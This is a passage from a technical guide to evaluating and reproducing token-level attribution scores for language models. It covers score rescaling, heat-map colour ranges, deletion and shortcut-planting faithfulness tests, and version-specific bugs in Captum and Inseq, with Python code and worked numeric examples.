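Making each step's scores sum to 1 hides how large they were. If two input tokens have raw scores of 4 and 1 at one step and 0.04 and 0.01 at another, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2 both times. A token's share can also fall while its raw score stays the same. For example, a raw score of 2 drops from half of the total to a fifth when the sum of the other tokens' scores rises from 2 to 8.

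The growing prefix has a similar effect. With a ten-token prompt, the average input token has a share of 0.10 for the first output token. For the 91st, the input also includes 90 generated tokens, so the average share is 0.01. A prompt word's share may therefore decline through a long answer only because the total is split among more tokens. Comparing shares between a short prompt and a long one has the same problem.

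Inseq's `weight_attributions` function multiplies the scores at each step by a recorded step function. If the step function is the output token's probability, the steps no longer have equal totals, but the model's most confident predictions count most. In the "think outside the box" illustration, "box" would have almost twice the weight of "think", although the prompt had much more influence on "think". `kl_divergence` might be better for studying the prompt's influence, with a version of the prompt that lacks the relevant information as the alternative context. `weight_attributions` replaces the original scores, so it is safer to save them first.

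Signed scores need a different kind of rescaling because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel out. Scores of 0.51 and −0.50 add up to 0.01, and dividing by that total turns them into 51 and −50. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives about 0.50 and −0.50, which preserves the signs and keeps every result between −1 and 1. The results are still comparable only within one step.

### Reading the colours

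Captum's heat maps show positive scores in blue, negative scores in red and zero in white. The largest absolute score in the matrix sets the color range, so one very high score makes all the others look pale, and a matrix whose largest score is 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose largest score is 1. Captum's code for displaying image attributions warns users when all the values are close to zero. Its plots for language models do not, though they print each score in its cell to four decimal places.

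Inseq sets the colour range from the lowest and highest scores across all the texts it displays together. Adding a text can therefore change the colours of the others without changing their scores. Users can prevent this by setting `min_val` and `max_val`, which is particularly important for figures that readers will compare. Inseq's matrix has a row for each input token, while Captum's has a row for each output token, so a dark row in one corresponds to a dark column in the other.

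In LIT and Ecco, darker colours mean higher scores. LIT lets users adjust the colour intensity, which helps when many segments have low scores but can also make small differences look important. Two screenshots are comparable only if they have the same intensity setting and segment size. Ecco's detailed view shows a percentage beside each token, which is safer than judging the score from the shade.

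## Testing whether the scores reflect the model

Even when a toolkit computes, combines and displays scores correctly, they can misdescribe the model. Four tests can reveal this. From least to most effort, they are randomising the model's weights, checking completeness, removing the highest-scoring tokens, and planting a shortcut that the attribution method should find.

### Randomising the weights

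If scores reflect what a model has learned, they should change when random numbers replace its trained weights:

1. Attribute a few dozen texts with the trained model and save the scores.
2. Load a copy of the model with random weights. In Transformers, `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config(model.config)` creates one for a decoder-only model.
3. Use forced decoding to attribute the same output texts with the copy, keeping the method, target and aggregation the same.
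4. For each text, compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

A correlation of 0.9 would mean that the scores depend mainly on something both models share, such as the positions of the tokens. A correlation of 0.3 is harder to interpret, because the last input token has the most direct route to the next prediction in any decoder-only model, trained or not, and so may score highly in both. Leaving the last few tokens out of the comparison reduces this effect.

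The test can expose a bad method but can't show that a method is good, because random numbers would also pass. So would ReAGent when it returns its random starting scores. Adebayo and colleagues made such checks well known in 2018. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) lists them among the results that pushed researchers towards methods that intervene in a model's calculations.

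### Checking completeness

For integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, the gap between the total score and the change in output is easiest to judge as a relative error:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i \phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x')\big]\right|}{\left|f(x) - f(x')\right|}$$

If a token's log probability rises from −10.8 to −0.2 and the signed scores add up to 10.1, the error is 0.5 out of 10.6, or about 5%. A small error shows only that the arithmetic is right, because a method can divide the correct total among the wrong tokens.

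### Removing the highest-scoring tokens

A deletion test measures whether the tokens with high scores affect the output more than other tokens do:

1. Record the probability of the output text, which stays fixed throughout.
2. Replace the $k$ highest-scoring input tokens with a filler and record the new probability.
3. Repeat this for several values of $k$ and average the falls in probability.
4. Do the same with tokens in random order, at least 20 times, and average the results.
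5. Repeat the test on a few hundred texts.

The fall in probability is usually known as comprehensiveness. The companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and replaces the rest.

Suppose that a ten-word prompt mentions Tennessee, and the model gives "Nashville" a probability of 0.80 as the next word. Two attribution methods rank the words differently, with these invented results:

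| Words removed | Probability, method A | Probability, method B | Probability, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| *Average fall in probability* | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| *Average fall in log probability* | 1.73 | 1.81 | 0.24 |

Both methods clearly beat the random order, but method A does better on probability and method B on log probability. Method A also finds the most important word, while method B does better once two or more words are removed. If keeping only method A's top two words leaves a probability of 0.50, its sufficiency is a fall of 0.30. For sufficiency, a smaller fall is better.

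Some papers reverse these directions. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the test to models that return only text. The adapted test prompts the model with only the selected sentences, or with everything else, and uses a second model to estimate whether the new text still implies the original sentence. High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are then good results, so comparing tables from two papers requires checking their definitions first.

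The following code runs the removal test on a decoder-only Hugging Face model:

```python
import torch

def answer_log_prob(model, prompt_ids, answer_ids):
    ids = torch.cat([prompt_ids, answer_ids]).unsqueeze(0)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(ids).logits[0, len(prompt_ids) - 1 : -1]
    log_probs = logits.log_softmax(dim=-1)
    return log_probs.gather(1, answer_ids.unsqueeze(1)).sum().item()

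def deletion_drop(model, prompt_ids, answer_ids, order, k, filler_id):
    changed = prompt_ids.clone()
    changed[order[:k]] = filler_id
    return (answer_log_prob(model, prompt_ids, answer_ids)
            - answer_log_prob(model, changed, answer_ids))
```

For the method under test, `order` is `scores.argsort(descending=True)`, and for the random comparison it is `torch.randperm(len(scores))`. Both should leave the start-of-text marker in place.

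### Planting a shortcut

The most expensive test requires training a model, but it comes closest to providing a known right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed it for text classifiers, in the study that Inseq's release notes later cited in support of the L2 norm:

1. Choose a rule, for example that the invented token "#0" makes a text negative and "#1" makes it positive.
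2. Insert the tokens into copies of some training texts, label the copies according to the rule, and add them to the original data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be almost always right and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Attribute the first model's predictions and check how highly the planted tokens rank.

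The main metric, precision, is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. A second metric, mean rank, measures how far down the list of tokens, ranked by score, a user must go to find all the shortcut tokens.

Bastings and colleagues used two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. As well as the single-token rule, they tried a rule that applies only if another special token is present and a rule that depends on the order of two tokens. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network. Models trained on the mixed data were right on at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of dataset and rule:

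| Method | Precision, BERT | Precision, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word filler, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

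For BERT, the simplest method, plain gradients, performed best by a wide margin, provided that it used a norm. This is strong evidence against summing plain gradients, because a signed sum ranks tokens in the same order as the signed mean. It is much weaker evidence about Inseq's use of the norm for other methods. Bastings and colleagues computed gradient × input and integrated gradients only with signed sums, so they did not test integrated gradients with the L2 norm that Inseq applies by default.

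The results also show that a completeness check guarantees little. Increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000 hardly changed the precision of integrated gradients, but changing the baseline often had a large effect. In the simplest film-review test with BERT, precision was 0.29 with a zero baseline and 0.71 with the mask token. It fell from 0.71 to 0.48 when the target was the probability, Inseq's default, instead of the logit.

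With a zero baseline, integrated gradients matched gradient × input to two decimal places in all nine BERT tests. Bastings and colleagues conclude that the extra interpolation points made no difference. But such a close match between two different formulas is surprising and worth checking in any replication. All their results come from a single training run.

A user can adapt the procedure to a generative model by fine-tuning a small one so that an invented word in the prompt always produces a particular answer. A method that misses the invented word is unlikely to find anything subtler, but one that finds it may still fail on ordinary text, where a model combines many weak cues. Switching from BERT to the LSTM was enough to lower the gradient norm's precision to about 0.5 in most tests.

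### Comparisons on generative models

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six decoder-only models, with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They used a softer form of the deletion test. Instead of replacing the top tokens, they set numbers in each token's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depended on the token's score. They then measured how far the model's whole prediction moved, using the Hellinger distance:

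$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v \in V} \left(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{P'(v)}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance between two predictions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. If the probabilities of three candidate tokens change from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the distance is 0.33.

The test divides this distance by the distance that results from setting the entire input to zero. If zeroing the input gives a distance of 0.80, a distance of 0.33 after removing important tokens gives a comprehensiveness score (Soft-NC) of 0.41. For sufficiency (Soft-NS), the test keeps the important tokens and subtracts the ratio from 1, so the same distance of 0.33 gives a score of 0.59. Higher is better for both scores.

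There were three tasks. In the first, a passage contains a hint, such as "Tennessee" for "Nashville", and an irrelevant sentence. The others were 200 questions about short stories and 238 biographies to continue. The table gives the logarithm of each score divided by the score for random attributions, averaged over the models, so zero means no better than random:

| Method | Soft-NC: hints | Soft-NC: stories | Soft-NC: biographies | Soft-NS: hints | Soft-NS: stories | Soft-NS: biographies |
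|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| Input × gradient | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
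| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. Last-layer attention, which Inseq's attention method returns by default, was close to random throughout. Only ReAGent and integrated gradients were above zero in every column.

ReAGent's lead depends on its settings, at least on the hints task with the smallest GPT-2 that Zhao and Shan tested. Its Soft-NC there ranged from 1.48 to 4.01 as they varied the settings, and integrated gradients scored 1.83, so some settings would have put ReAGent behind. Zhao and Shan use the 4.01 in their main results, which they describe as averages of three runs, but their list of settings gives 4.01 for five runs and lower values for three.

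In a second test in the same paper, Zhao and Shan took the highest-scoring tokens for each passage in the hints task and checked whether they included the hint and avoided the irrelevant sentence. On the same GPT-2 model, ReAGent's top tokens included the hint 93% of the time and avoided the irrelevant sentence 71% of the time. The figures for last-layer attention were 90% and 75%. This test assumes that the model used the hint a person would use, but the results suggest that last-layer attention is more informative than it appears in the table.

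If the logarithms in the table are natural, 5.40 means ReAGent scored about 220 times as high as random attributions. Setting the whole input to zero gives a Soft-NC of 1, so the random attributions probably removed very little. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies this as a general flaw in the soft tests. A method that gives every token a score of 0.9 keeps 90% of the input, so it does well on sufficiency without distinguishing between tokens.

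They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$ that brings their average to a chosen target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. With a target of 0.5, the method that scores every token 0.9 needs a power of about 6.6 and then keeps a random half of the input, like any other uninformative method. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets between 0 and 1 and combine the results.

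On Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The sufficiency result is more convincing because the Grad-ELLM paper, like Zhao and Shan's, was testing its own method.

Larger tests have compared fewer kinds of method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 texts for each combination of model and dataset. Their results depended partly on stopping after 20% of the tokens had been removed. In the one case where PartitionSHAP did better overall, MExGen's versions did better over the first 5% of tokens removed.

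*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* reports that in all 40 deletion tests on two question-answering datasets, CAGE beat the usual practice of keeping only the direct scores. The improvement was 11% on average and up to 30%. On maths problems, it was 16% on average and up to 37%. The 40 tests aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and texts with five attribution methods and two measures. But they support tracing influence through intermediate tokens when a model reasons before answering.

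### Why deletion tests are disputed

The main objection is that removing tokens produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. If a prompt has three end-of-text markers in the middle of a sentence, the output may change because the prompt is strange rather than because information is missing. The random comparison helps only partly, since removing a verb may damage a sentence more than removing an adjective.

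Soft tests were meant to reduce this problem, but they still give the model embeddings that match no real token. Huang and Chan's version softens only the choice of tokens. It still keeps each token or sets it to zero as a whole, so each altered input is as unnatural as in an ordinary deletion test. Huang and Chan also offer a version that freezes the attention weights at their original values, so that it measures only the loss of a token's content. This test is narrower, but its results are easier to interpret.

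*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter solution in which scores count as faithful only if training prepared the model for the kind of change used in the test. If the test masks tokens, for example, the model must have seen masked text in training. Bastings and colleagues' results with LIME fit this idea. For BERT, the unknown-word token usually worked better as a filler than the mask token, perhaps because only the unknown-word token appeared during fine-tuning. Most users can't retrain a large model, but they can choose a filler that it has probably seen in similar positions.

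Another option is to average over plausible replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response $r$ with its average over every token that could have stood in that position:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v \in V} P(r \mid p_{\mu \to v}) \, P(v \mid p_{\neg\mu})}$$

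Here $p_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $\mu$, and $p_{\neg\mu}$ is the rest of the prompt. Suppose the position could hold "Tennessee", "Texas" or "Georgia", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Nashville" has a probability of 0.80 after "Tennessee" and 0.05 after the others. The weighted average is 0.425, so "Tennessee" scores 0.63. If replacing "Tennessee" with a meaningless filler lowered the probability of "Nashville" to 0.02, the score would be 3.69.

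The average keeps the prompt natural, but computing it exactly means scoring the response after every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues argue that the score is inherently correct because it follows from probability theory. That is true only for the quantity the formula defines, and a user who wants to know the effect of replacing Tennessee with Texas needs a different comparison.

Models can also answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* found that removing the selected sentences from biographies had a limited effect, whichever method selected them, because the models could write plausible text without them. A small change in output therefore doesn't show that the scores were wrong. Biographies of invented people would make the test more informative.

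A second objection is that deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion. If a test removes one token and uses the same target and filler as feature ablation, no method can beat feature ablation, because its top-ranked token is the one whose removal causes the largest fall. The advantage shrinks as the test removes more tokens. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested DistilBART on short news summaries, removing one unit at a time scored 13.1, while their versions of LIME and Shapley values scored 13.6 and 13.8.

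ReAGent's results suggest a similar bias. Replacing tokens with random words instead of RoBERTa's suggestions gave a higher Soft-NC on all six models, even though random words produce less natural text. The test uses unnatural inputs, so it may reward a method that does the same. The random words also needed far more rounds, which could also explain the higher scores. However, random words of the same part of speech needed many more rounds too, and they scored lower than RoBERTa's suggestions on five of the six models.

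Arora and colleagues see no problem with training a method for its test, because they think a method should directly optimise the task the user cares about. Their Matryoshka Attribution, which scores a model's internal components rather than its input, learns to preserve the model's behaviour when all but the highest-scoring components are altered. The benchmark measures much the same thing. This approach is reasonable if the user wants to predict the effect of removing something, but less helpful for learning how the unaltered model reached its answer, because the test only approximates that question.

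They also point out that a random ranking scores about 0.25 on that benchmark because performance recovers as the last half of the components are restored. A deletion score therefore means little unless it is compared with the random score.

### What the libraries offer

Captum's infidelity measure uses the scores to predict the effect of a change and compares the prediction with the actual effect:

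$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\sum_i I_i \phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\right)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a random change to the input, and lower values are better. In the earlier golf example, being a lawyer or living in Palm Coast was enough on its own to raise the probability of golf from 0.2 to 0.8. Feature ablation scored both facts zero, and Shapley values gave each 0.3. If $I_i$ is 1 for a removed fact and 0 for the other, the squared errors are:

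| Facts removed | Actual fall | Feature ablation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Palm Coast | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| *Average* | | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Shapley values do better on average, but feature ablation would score perfectly if the test removed only one fact at a time. Captum lets the user define how the test changes the input, so a published infidelity score should come with a description of those changes.

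Captum's other measure, sensitivity, is the largest relative change in the scores after a small change to the input. It measures stability rather than faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same scores would get a perfect result. Both measures work on arrays of numbers, so with a language model the user has to apply them to embeddings or, as above, to switches that turn features on and off.

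LIT's website has a demonstration that uses Bastings and colleagues' altered datasets and models. It is an easy way to see methods succeed and fail at finding a known shortcut, but it covers only classifiers.

Inseq has no built-in evaluation measures. In 2023, Sarti and colleagues asked users to validate its explanations case by case and not to use them in high-risk or user-facing settings. Users can still run a deletion test fairly easily, because with the dummy method they can force the original output after an altered prompt and get the new token probabilities.

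Evaluation packages such as ERASER and ferret have mostly been used for classifiers. Zhao and Shan's published code is a starting point for soft tests on generative models, but a user should add Huang and Chan's correction.

Some newer tools use "faithfulness" to mean something other than whether the scores reflect the model. ELIA, from Eidt and Feldhus, uses Inseq to compute scores and a second model to describe them in words. Its faithfulness figure is the share of claims in those descriptions that its checker accepted as consistent with the attribution data. This was 86.8% for plain gradients, 91.8% for integrated gradients and 88.0% for occlusion. A description could reach 100% even if the scores had nothing to do with how the model being explained produced its answer.

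## Reproducing a result in another library or version

Reproducing published attribution scores can mean checking whether the same code gives the same numbers again, whether another implementation of the same method gives them too, or whether a different method supports the same conclusion. A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. A fixed random seed makes even badly sampled Shapley values repeatable, and two libraries can produce scores that match to six decimal places because they run the same faulty code.

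### Running the same code again

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and feature ablation have no random steps, so repeated runs should differ only through rounding. Rounding is usually harmless with 32-bit numbers, but many models run in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If a model outputs a logit of about 20 in this format and removing a word should lower it by 0.03, the measured change may be either 0 or 0.125.

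LIME, Kernel SHAP, Shapley value sampling and ReAGent all depend on random choices, so their scores vary more. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) computed ten explanations of each input with Kernel SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The explanations became more stable with more samples for all the models it tested.

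Averaging over more feature orders reduces the error slowly, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Suppose a word's effect varies between feature orders with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 25 orders leaves a standard error of 0.1, and halving it takes 100 orders. With 25 orders, two words whose true Shapley values differ by 0.05 could easily swap ranks in a second run.

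Setting a seed makes the scores repeatable but doesn't reduce the sampling error. According to Ecosyste.ms, Inseq 0.5.0 stopped forcing a seed during attribution, so a script that always returned the same LIME scores in version 0.4.0 may now return slightly different ones on each run. The newer behaviour is more useful for judging a result because it exposes the sampling error. A paper can set a seed for its main results and also report how much the scores vary across five or ten other seeds.

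### Finding the first difference

If two libraries give different scores, one way to find out why is to follow the same short text through both and stop at the first stage where they differ. This is quicker than comparing heat maps, because any earlier difference can affect the colours. The text should be in a batch of its own, with the output fixed, the model in evaluation mode and, if memory allows, 32-bit weights.

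| Compare | Common causes of a difference |
|---|---|
| Token IDs of the prompt and output | Start-of-text marker, chat template, spaces, splitting the prompt and answer separately |
| Logits from one forward pass | Model revision, numerical precision, quantisation, attention implementation, padding |
| Raw gradients or outputs after ablation | Attribution target, baseline, number and position of integration points, number of samples, seed |
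| Token scores | Aggregation, multiplication by the input, rescaling, which tokens share the total |
| Rankings | Signed or absolute order, merged words, excluded special tokens, near-ties |

If both runs save their results as PyTorch tensors, a short function can do the first four comparisons:

```python
import torch

def first_difference(a, b, tol=1e-4):
    if not torch.equal(a["token_ids"], b["token_ids"]):
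        return "token_ids"
    for stage in ["logits", "raw", "token_scores"]:
        x, y = a[stage].double().cpu(), b[stage].double().cpu()
        if x.shape != y.shape:
            return stage
        atol = tol * x.nan_to_num(0.0, 0.0, 0.0).abs().max().item()
        if not torch.allclose(x, y, rtol=0, atol=atol, equal_nan=True):
            return stage
    return None
```

The token IDs must match exactly. The other stages may differ by up to 0.01% of the largest value. This tolerance is a reasonable starting point for 32-bit calculations but too strict for bfloat16. A missing value counts as a difference unless both runs have one in the same place.

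#### Token IDs

A single extra token at the start can noticeably change how the scores are distributed. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* applies integrated gradients to answers from OLMoE-1B-7B, an open chat model, to 120 factual questions. On average, 25% of the absolute attribution went to the question, 29% to the generated prefix and 10% to the system prompt. The other 36% went to the chat-template tokens, which mark the turns of a conversation, with much of that share going to the start-of-text marker. A library that hides all the template tokens and rescales the rest would give the question 39% instead of 25%.

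Since version 0.6.0, for example, Inseq has always included the start-of-text marker, if the model uses one, in the generated sequence and in the scores for that side of the matrix. If the marker and three words have shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the words would have shares of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 without the marker. The words stay in the same order, so a rank correlation that leaves out the marker would not change, but a reported finding that the first word receives "half of the attribution" would not reproduce. The extra token also moves every later token along by one position, so older scripts that refer to tokens by number need checking.

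Chat templates are a bigger problem, because the prompts differ if only one run uses a template. If the template already contains a start marker and the tokenizer adds another, the model receives two start markers. Passing the same saved list of token IDs to both libraries keeps the inputs identical, provided that neither library converts the IDs back into text and tokenizes it again.

#### Logits

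Loading the model once and passing the same object to both libraries removes most causes of different logits. Any remaining difference probably comes from padding, cached results for earlier positions, or dropout left on in one library.

Separate copies of the model may also use different attention implementations. Transformers can use a plain one, "eager", or a faster one built into PyTorch, SDPA (scaled dot-product attention). Both follow the same formula but can round differently. Methods that work inside the attention layers may also need a particular implementation. According to Inseq's change log, value zeroing was unusable with SDPA, the default for models such as Gemma, until a fix after version 0.6.0. Users of 0.6.0 can avoid this by loading the model with `model_kwargs={"attn_implementation": "eager"}`.

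The same change log lists a bug that is easier to overlook, in which Inseq's attention method replaced some zero scores with NaN, the code for a missing number. Token scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.2 average 0.2, but if the zero becomes NaN, software that skips missing values would give 0.3.

#### Raw gradients and ablated outputs

The plain gradient is the best result to compare first because it involves no baseline or sampling. If two libraries produce the same gradient but different integrated gradients, the difference must come from the baseline or how they approximate the integral.

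That approximation depends on where the integration points are placed as well as how many there are. In the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, ten points at the right-hand ends of equal intervals gave a score of 0.8 instead of the correct 1. Placing the points in the middle of the same intervals gives a score of exactly 1, because five of them fall on the sloping part instead of four.

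Adding points normally brings two implementations closer, but this can fail for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the model may switch sub-networks, causing jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. For 60 questions, *The Attribution Contract* measured the gap between the total score and the actual change in OLMoE's output. The median gap was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the sub-networks chosen for the real input reduced the gap to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. Anyone replicating a result on such a model therefore needs to know whether the choice of sub-networks was fixed, as well as how many points to use.

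Two libraries may also use different baselines without prominently documenting them. Inseq 0.4.0 corrected its end-of-text baseline for models whose padding token has an ID other than 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zeros to the average input reversed the sign of most scores. According to the survey, this is correct behaviour because the two baselines correspond to different questions, and it is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or claim that their scores are the only valid ones.

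#### Token scores and rankings

If the raw gradients match but the token scores don't, aggregation is the likely cause. Inseq changed its default aggregation in version 0.3.3, and Captum uses a different rule, so both should return signed sums without rescaling before their scores are compared. Captum's integrated gradients can also skip the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline, depending on the `multiply_by_inputs` setting, added in version 0.3.0. Two correct results that differ in this setting can have completely different token rankings.

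Exporting the scores can introduce further errors. Inseq 0.5.0 fixed its export for texts in which a token occurs more than once. The export produces dictionaries, which can hold only one value per label, so earlier versions may have lost one of the scores for a prompt with two copies of "the". Counting the rows in an old exported table will show whether any scores are missing.

Token rankings can differ even when every earlier step agrees. Rounding can swap the order of two tokens with scores of 0.2001 and 0.2000, which matters little unless a paper draws a conclusion from which word came first. It helps to report the overlap between the two lists of top tokens as well as the rank correlation, because a long prompt can have hundreds of unimportant tokens whose order is mostly noise.

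### Bugs and changed defaults

Updating a library can change published scores without any change to the user's code. These cases come from the release notes for Captum and Inseq on Ecosyste.ms:

| Version | Change | Results worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Captum 0.3.0 | Fixed DeepLIFT for internal layers, which gave wrong results or errors with some non-linear functions | Layer scores from earlier versions |
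| Captum 0.4.0 | Lowered LIME's default penalty from 1.0 to 0.01 | Earlier LIME scores, especially zeros |
| Captum 0.4.0 | Changed how Kernel SHAP draws its samples | Earlier scores for inputs with many features |
| Captum 0.5.0 | Let users set a small threshold in DeepLIFT | Comparisons with other DeepLIFT libraries |
| Captum 0.6.0 | Made LRP stop with an error if a model reuses a module | LRP scores from 0.4 and 0.5 for such models |
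| Inseq 0.5.0 | Corrected the outputs of LIME and occlusion | Scores from 0.4.0, which introduced both methods |
| Inseq 0.5.0 | Fixed the way it assigns scores to positions in decoder-only models | Earlier matrices for GPT-style models |

The notes on Inseq's LIME and occlusion give no details of the error, so a researcher can only learn whether an old result is affected by rerunning it. The researcher should first use the original versions of Inseq, Transformers and PyTorch, then change one thing at a time. If the first run reproduces the published scores and updating Inseq alone changes them, the cause is in Inseq.

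Captum's old LIME penalty shows how much damage a default can do. Suppose that LIME keeps each feature in half of its samples, independently of the others, and weights all samples equally. With the Lasso penalty as the scikit-learn library defines it, the fitted score is

$$\hat\phi_i = \operatorname{sign}(\phi_i)\,\max\big(|\phi_i| - 4\lambda,\; 0\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score without a penalty and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, every score between −4 and 4 becomes zero. A feature can't change a probability by more than 1, so every score for a probability target would be zero, however important the feature. With $\lambda = 0.01$, scores move only 0.04 closer to zero. Captum's developers made the change because users often got zeros, but someone who didn't know about the penalty could have reported them as evidence that no feature mattered.

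LRP's problem with reused modules could also go unnoticed. Developers sometimes use one ReLU object at several places in a network. LRP needs the values that passed through each place, and software that stores one set of values per object may overwrite the earlier ones. Since version 0.6.0, Captum raises an error when LRP is run on such a model. A script that ran in 0.5.0 and now fails with this error may have been producing wrong scores.

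### How well different implementations agree

The most detailed direct comparison involves small networks. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares innsight, an attribution package for the programming language R, with Captum and four other Python libraries: Zennit, iNNvestigate, DeepLIFT's original code and SHAP. The comparison uses 32 network designs, each with 50 sets of random weights, and 16 random inputs for each of the 1,600 resulting networks, and treats average differences of up to 0.000001 as rounding error.

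| Method | Result | Main cause of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | Mostly identical in all libraries | None of note |
| Integrated gradients | One library differed | Points in the middle of each interval instead of at the end |
| DeepLIFT | Mostly identical, with differences of up to 0.001 | Rounding where an activation function was nearly flat |
| DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines) | SHAP differed from Captum and innsight | Different treatment of max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values |
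| LRP, simple rule and ε-rule | Mostly identical after matching the rule for pooling layers | Rounding and small stabilising terms |
| LRP, α-β rule | iNNvestigate differed in networks with bias terms | Different definitions of a bias term's positive and negative parts |

This is encouraging for simple gradients, but it also shows that two libraries can use the same name for different calculations. Language models rarely use max pooling, but many use bias terms, and GPT-2 has them throughout. The networks were shallow and untrained, so the test is weak evidence of how rounding errors build up over dozens of layers.

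*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews six libraries for explaining models that classify time series, such as sound or heart recordings. It reports that the same method can give substantially different explanations in different libraries.

There seems to be no systematic comparison of this kind for generative language models. Agreement between Captum, Inseq and Ecco would be weak evidence anyway, because they share many of Captum's methods. Peter and colleagues found the same pattern among time-series libraries. tsCaptum wraps Captum's methods, SIGN-XAI-2 extends Zennit, and Quantus reuses code from both.

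A more independent check is to apply the method to a model whose correct scores are known. For *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen tested his integrated gradients code on a linear model, where each input's correct score is its weight times its difference from the baseline. The code was accurate to within 0.001%, so a programming error was unlikely to explain the large gaps on OLMoE.

Another option is to compare two methods that should give the same result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that LRP with the ε-rule equals gradient × input on ReLU networks without bias terms, if ε is negligible. For example, a network might have one hidden unit, $h = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, and an output of $3h$. With inputs of 2 and 1, the output is 9. The gradients are 6 and −3, so gradient × input gives 12 and −3. LRP divides the 9 in proportion to the inputs' contributions to $h$, which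 are 4 and −1 out of 3, and also gets 12 and −3. If a library's two methods give different results on such a network, at least one has a bug. For the same reason, the two methods don't provide separate evidence about a model that nearly meets these conditions.

### When different methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often gave different explanations of the same prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve them.

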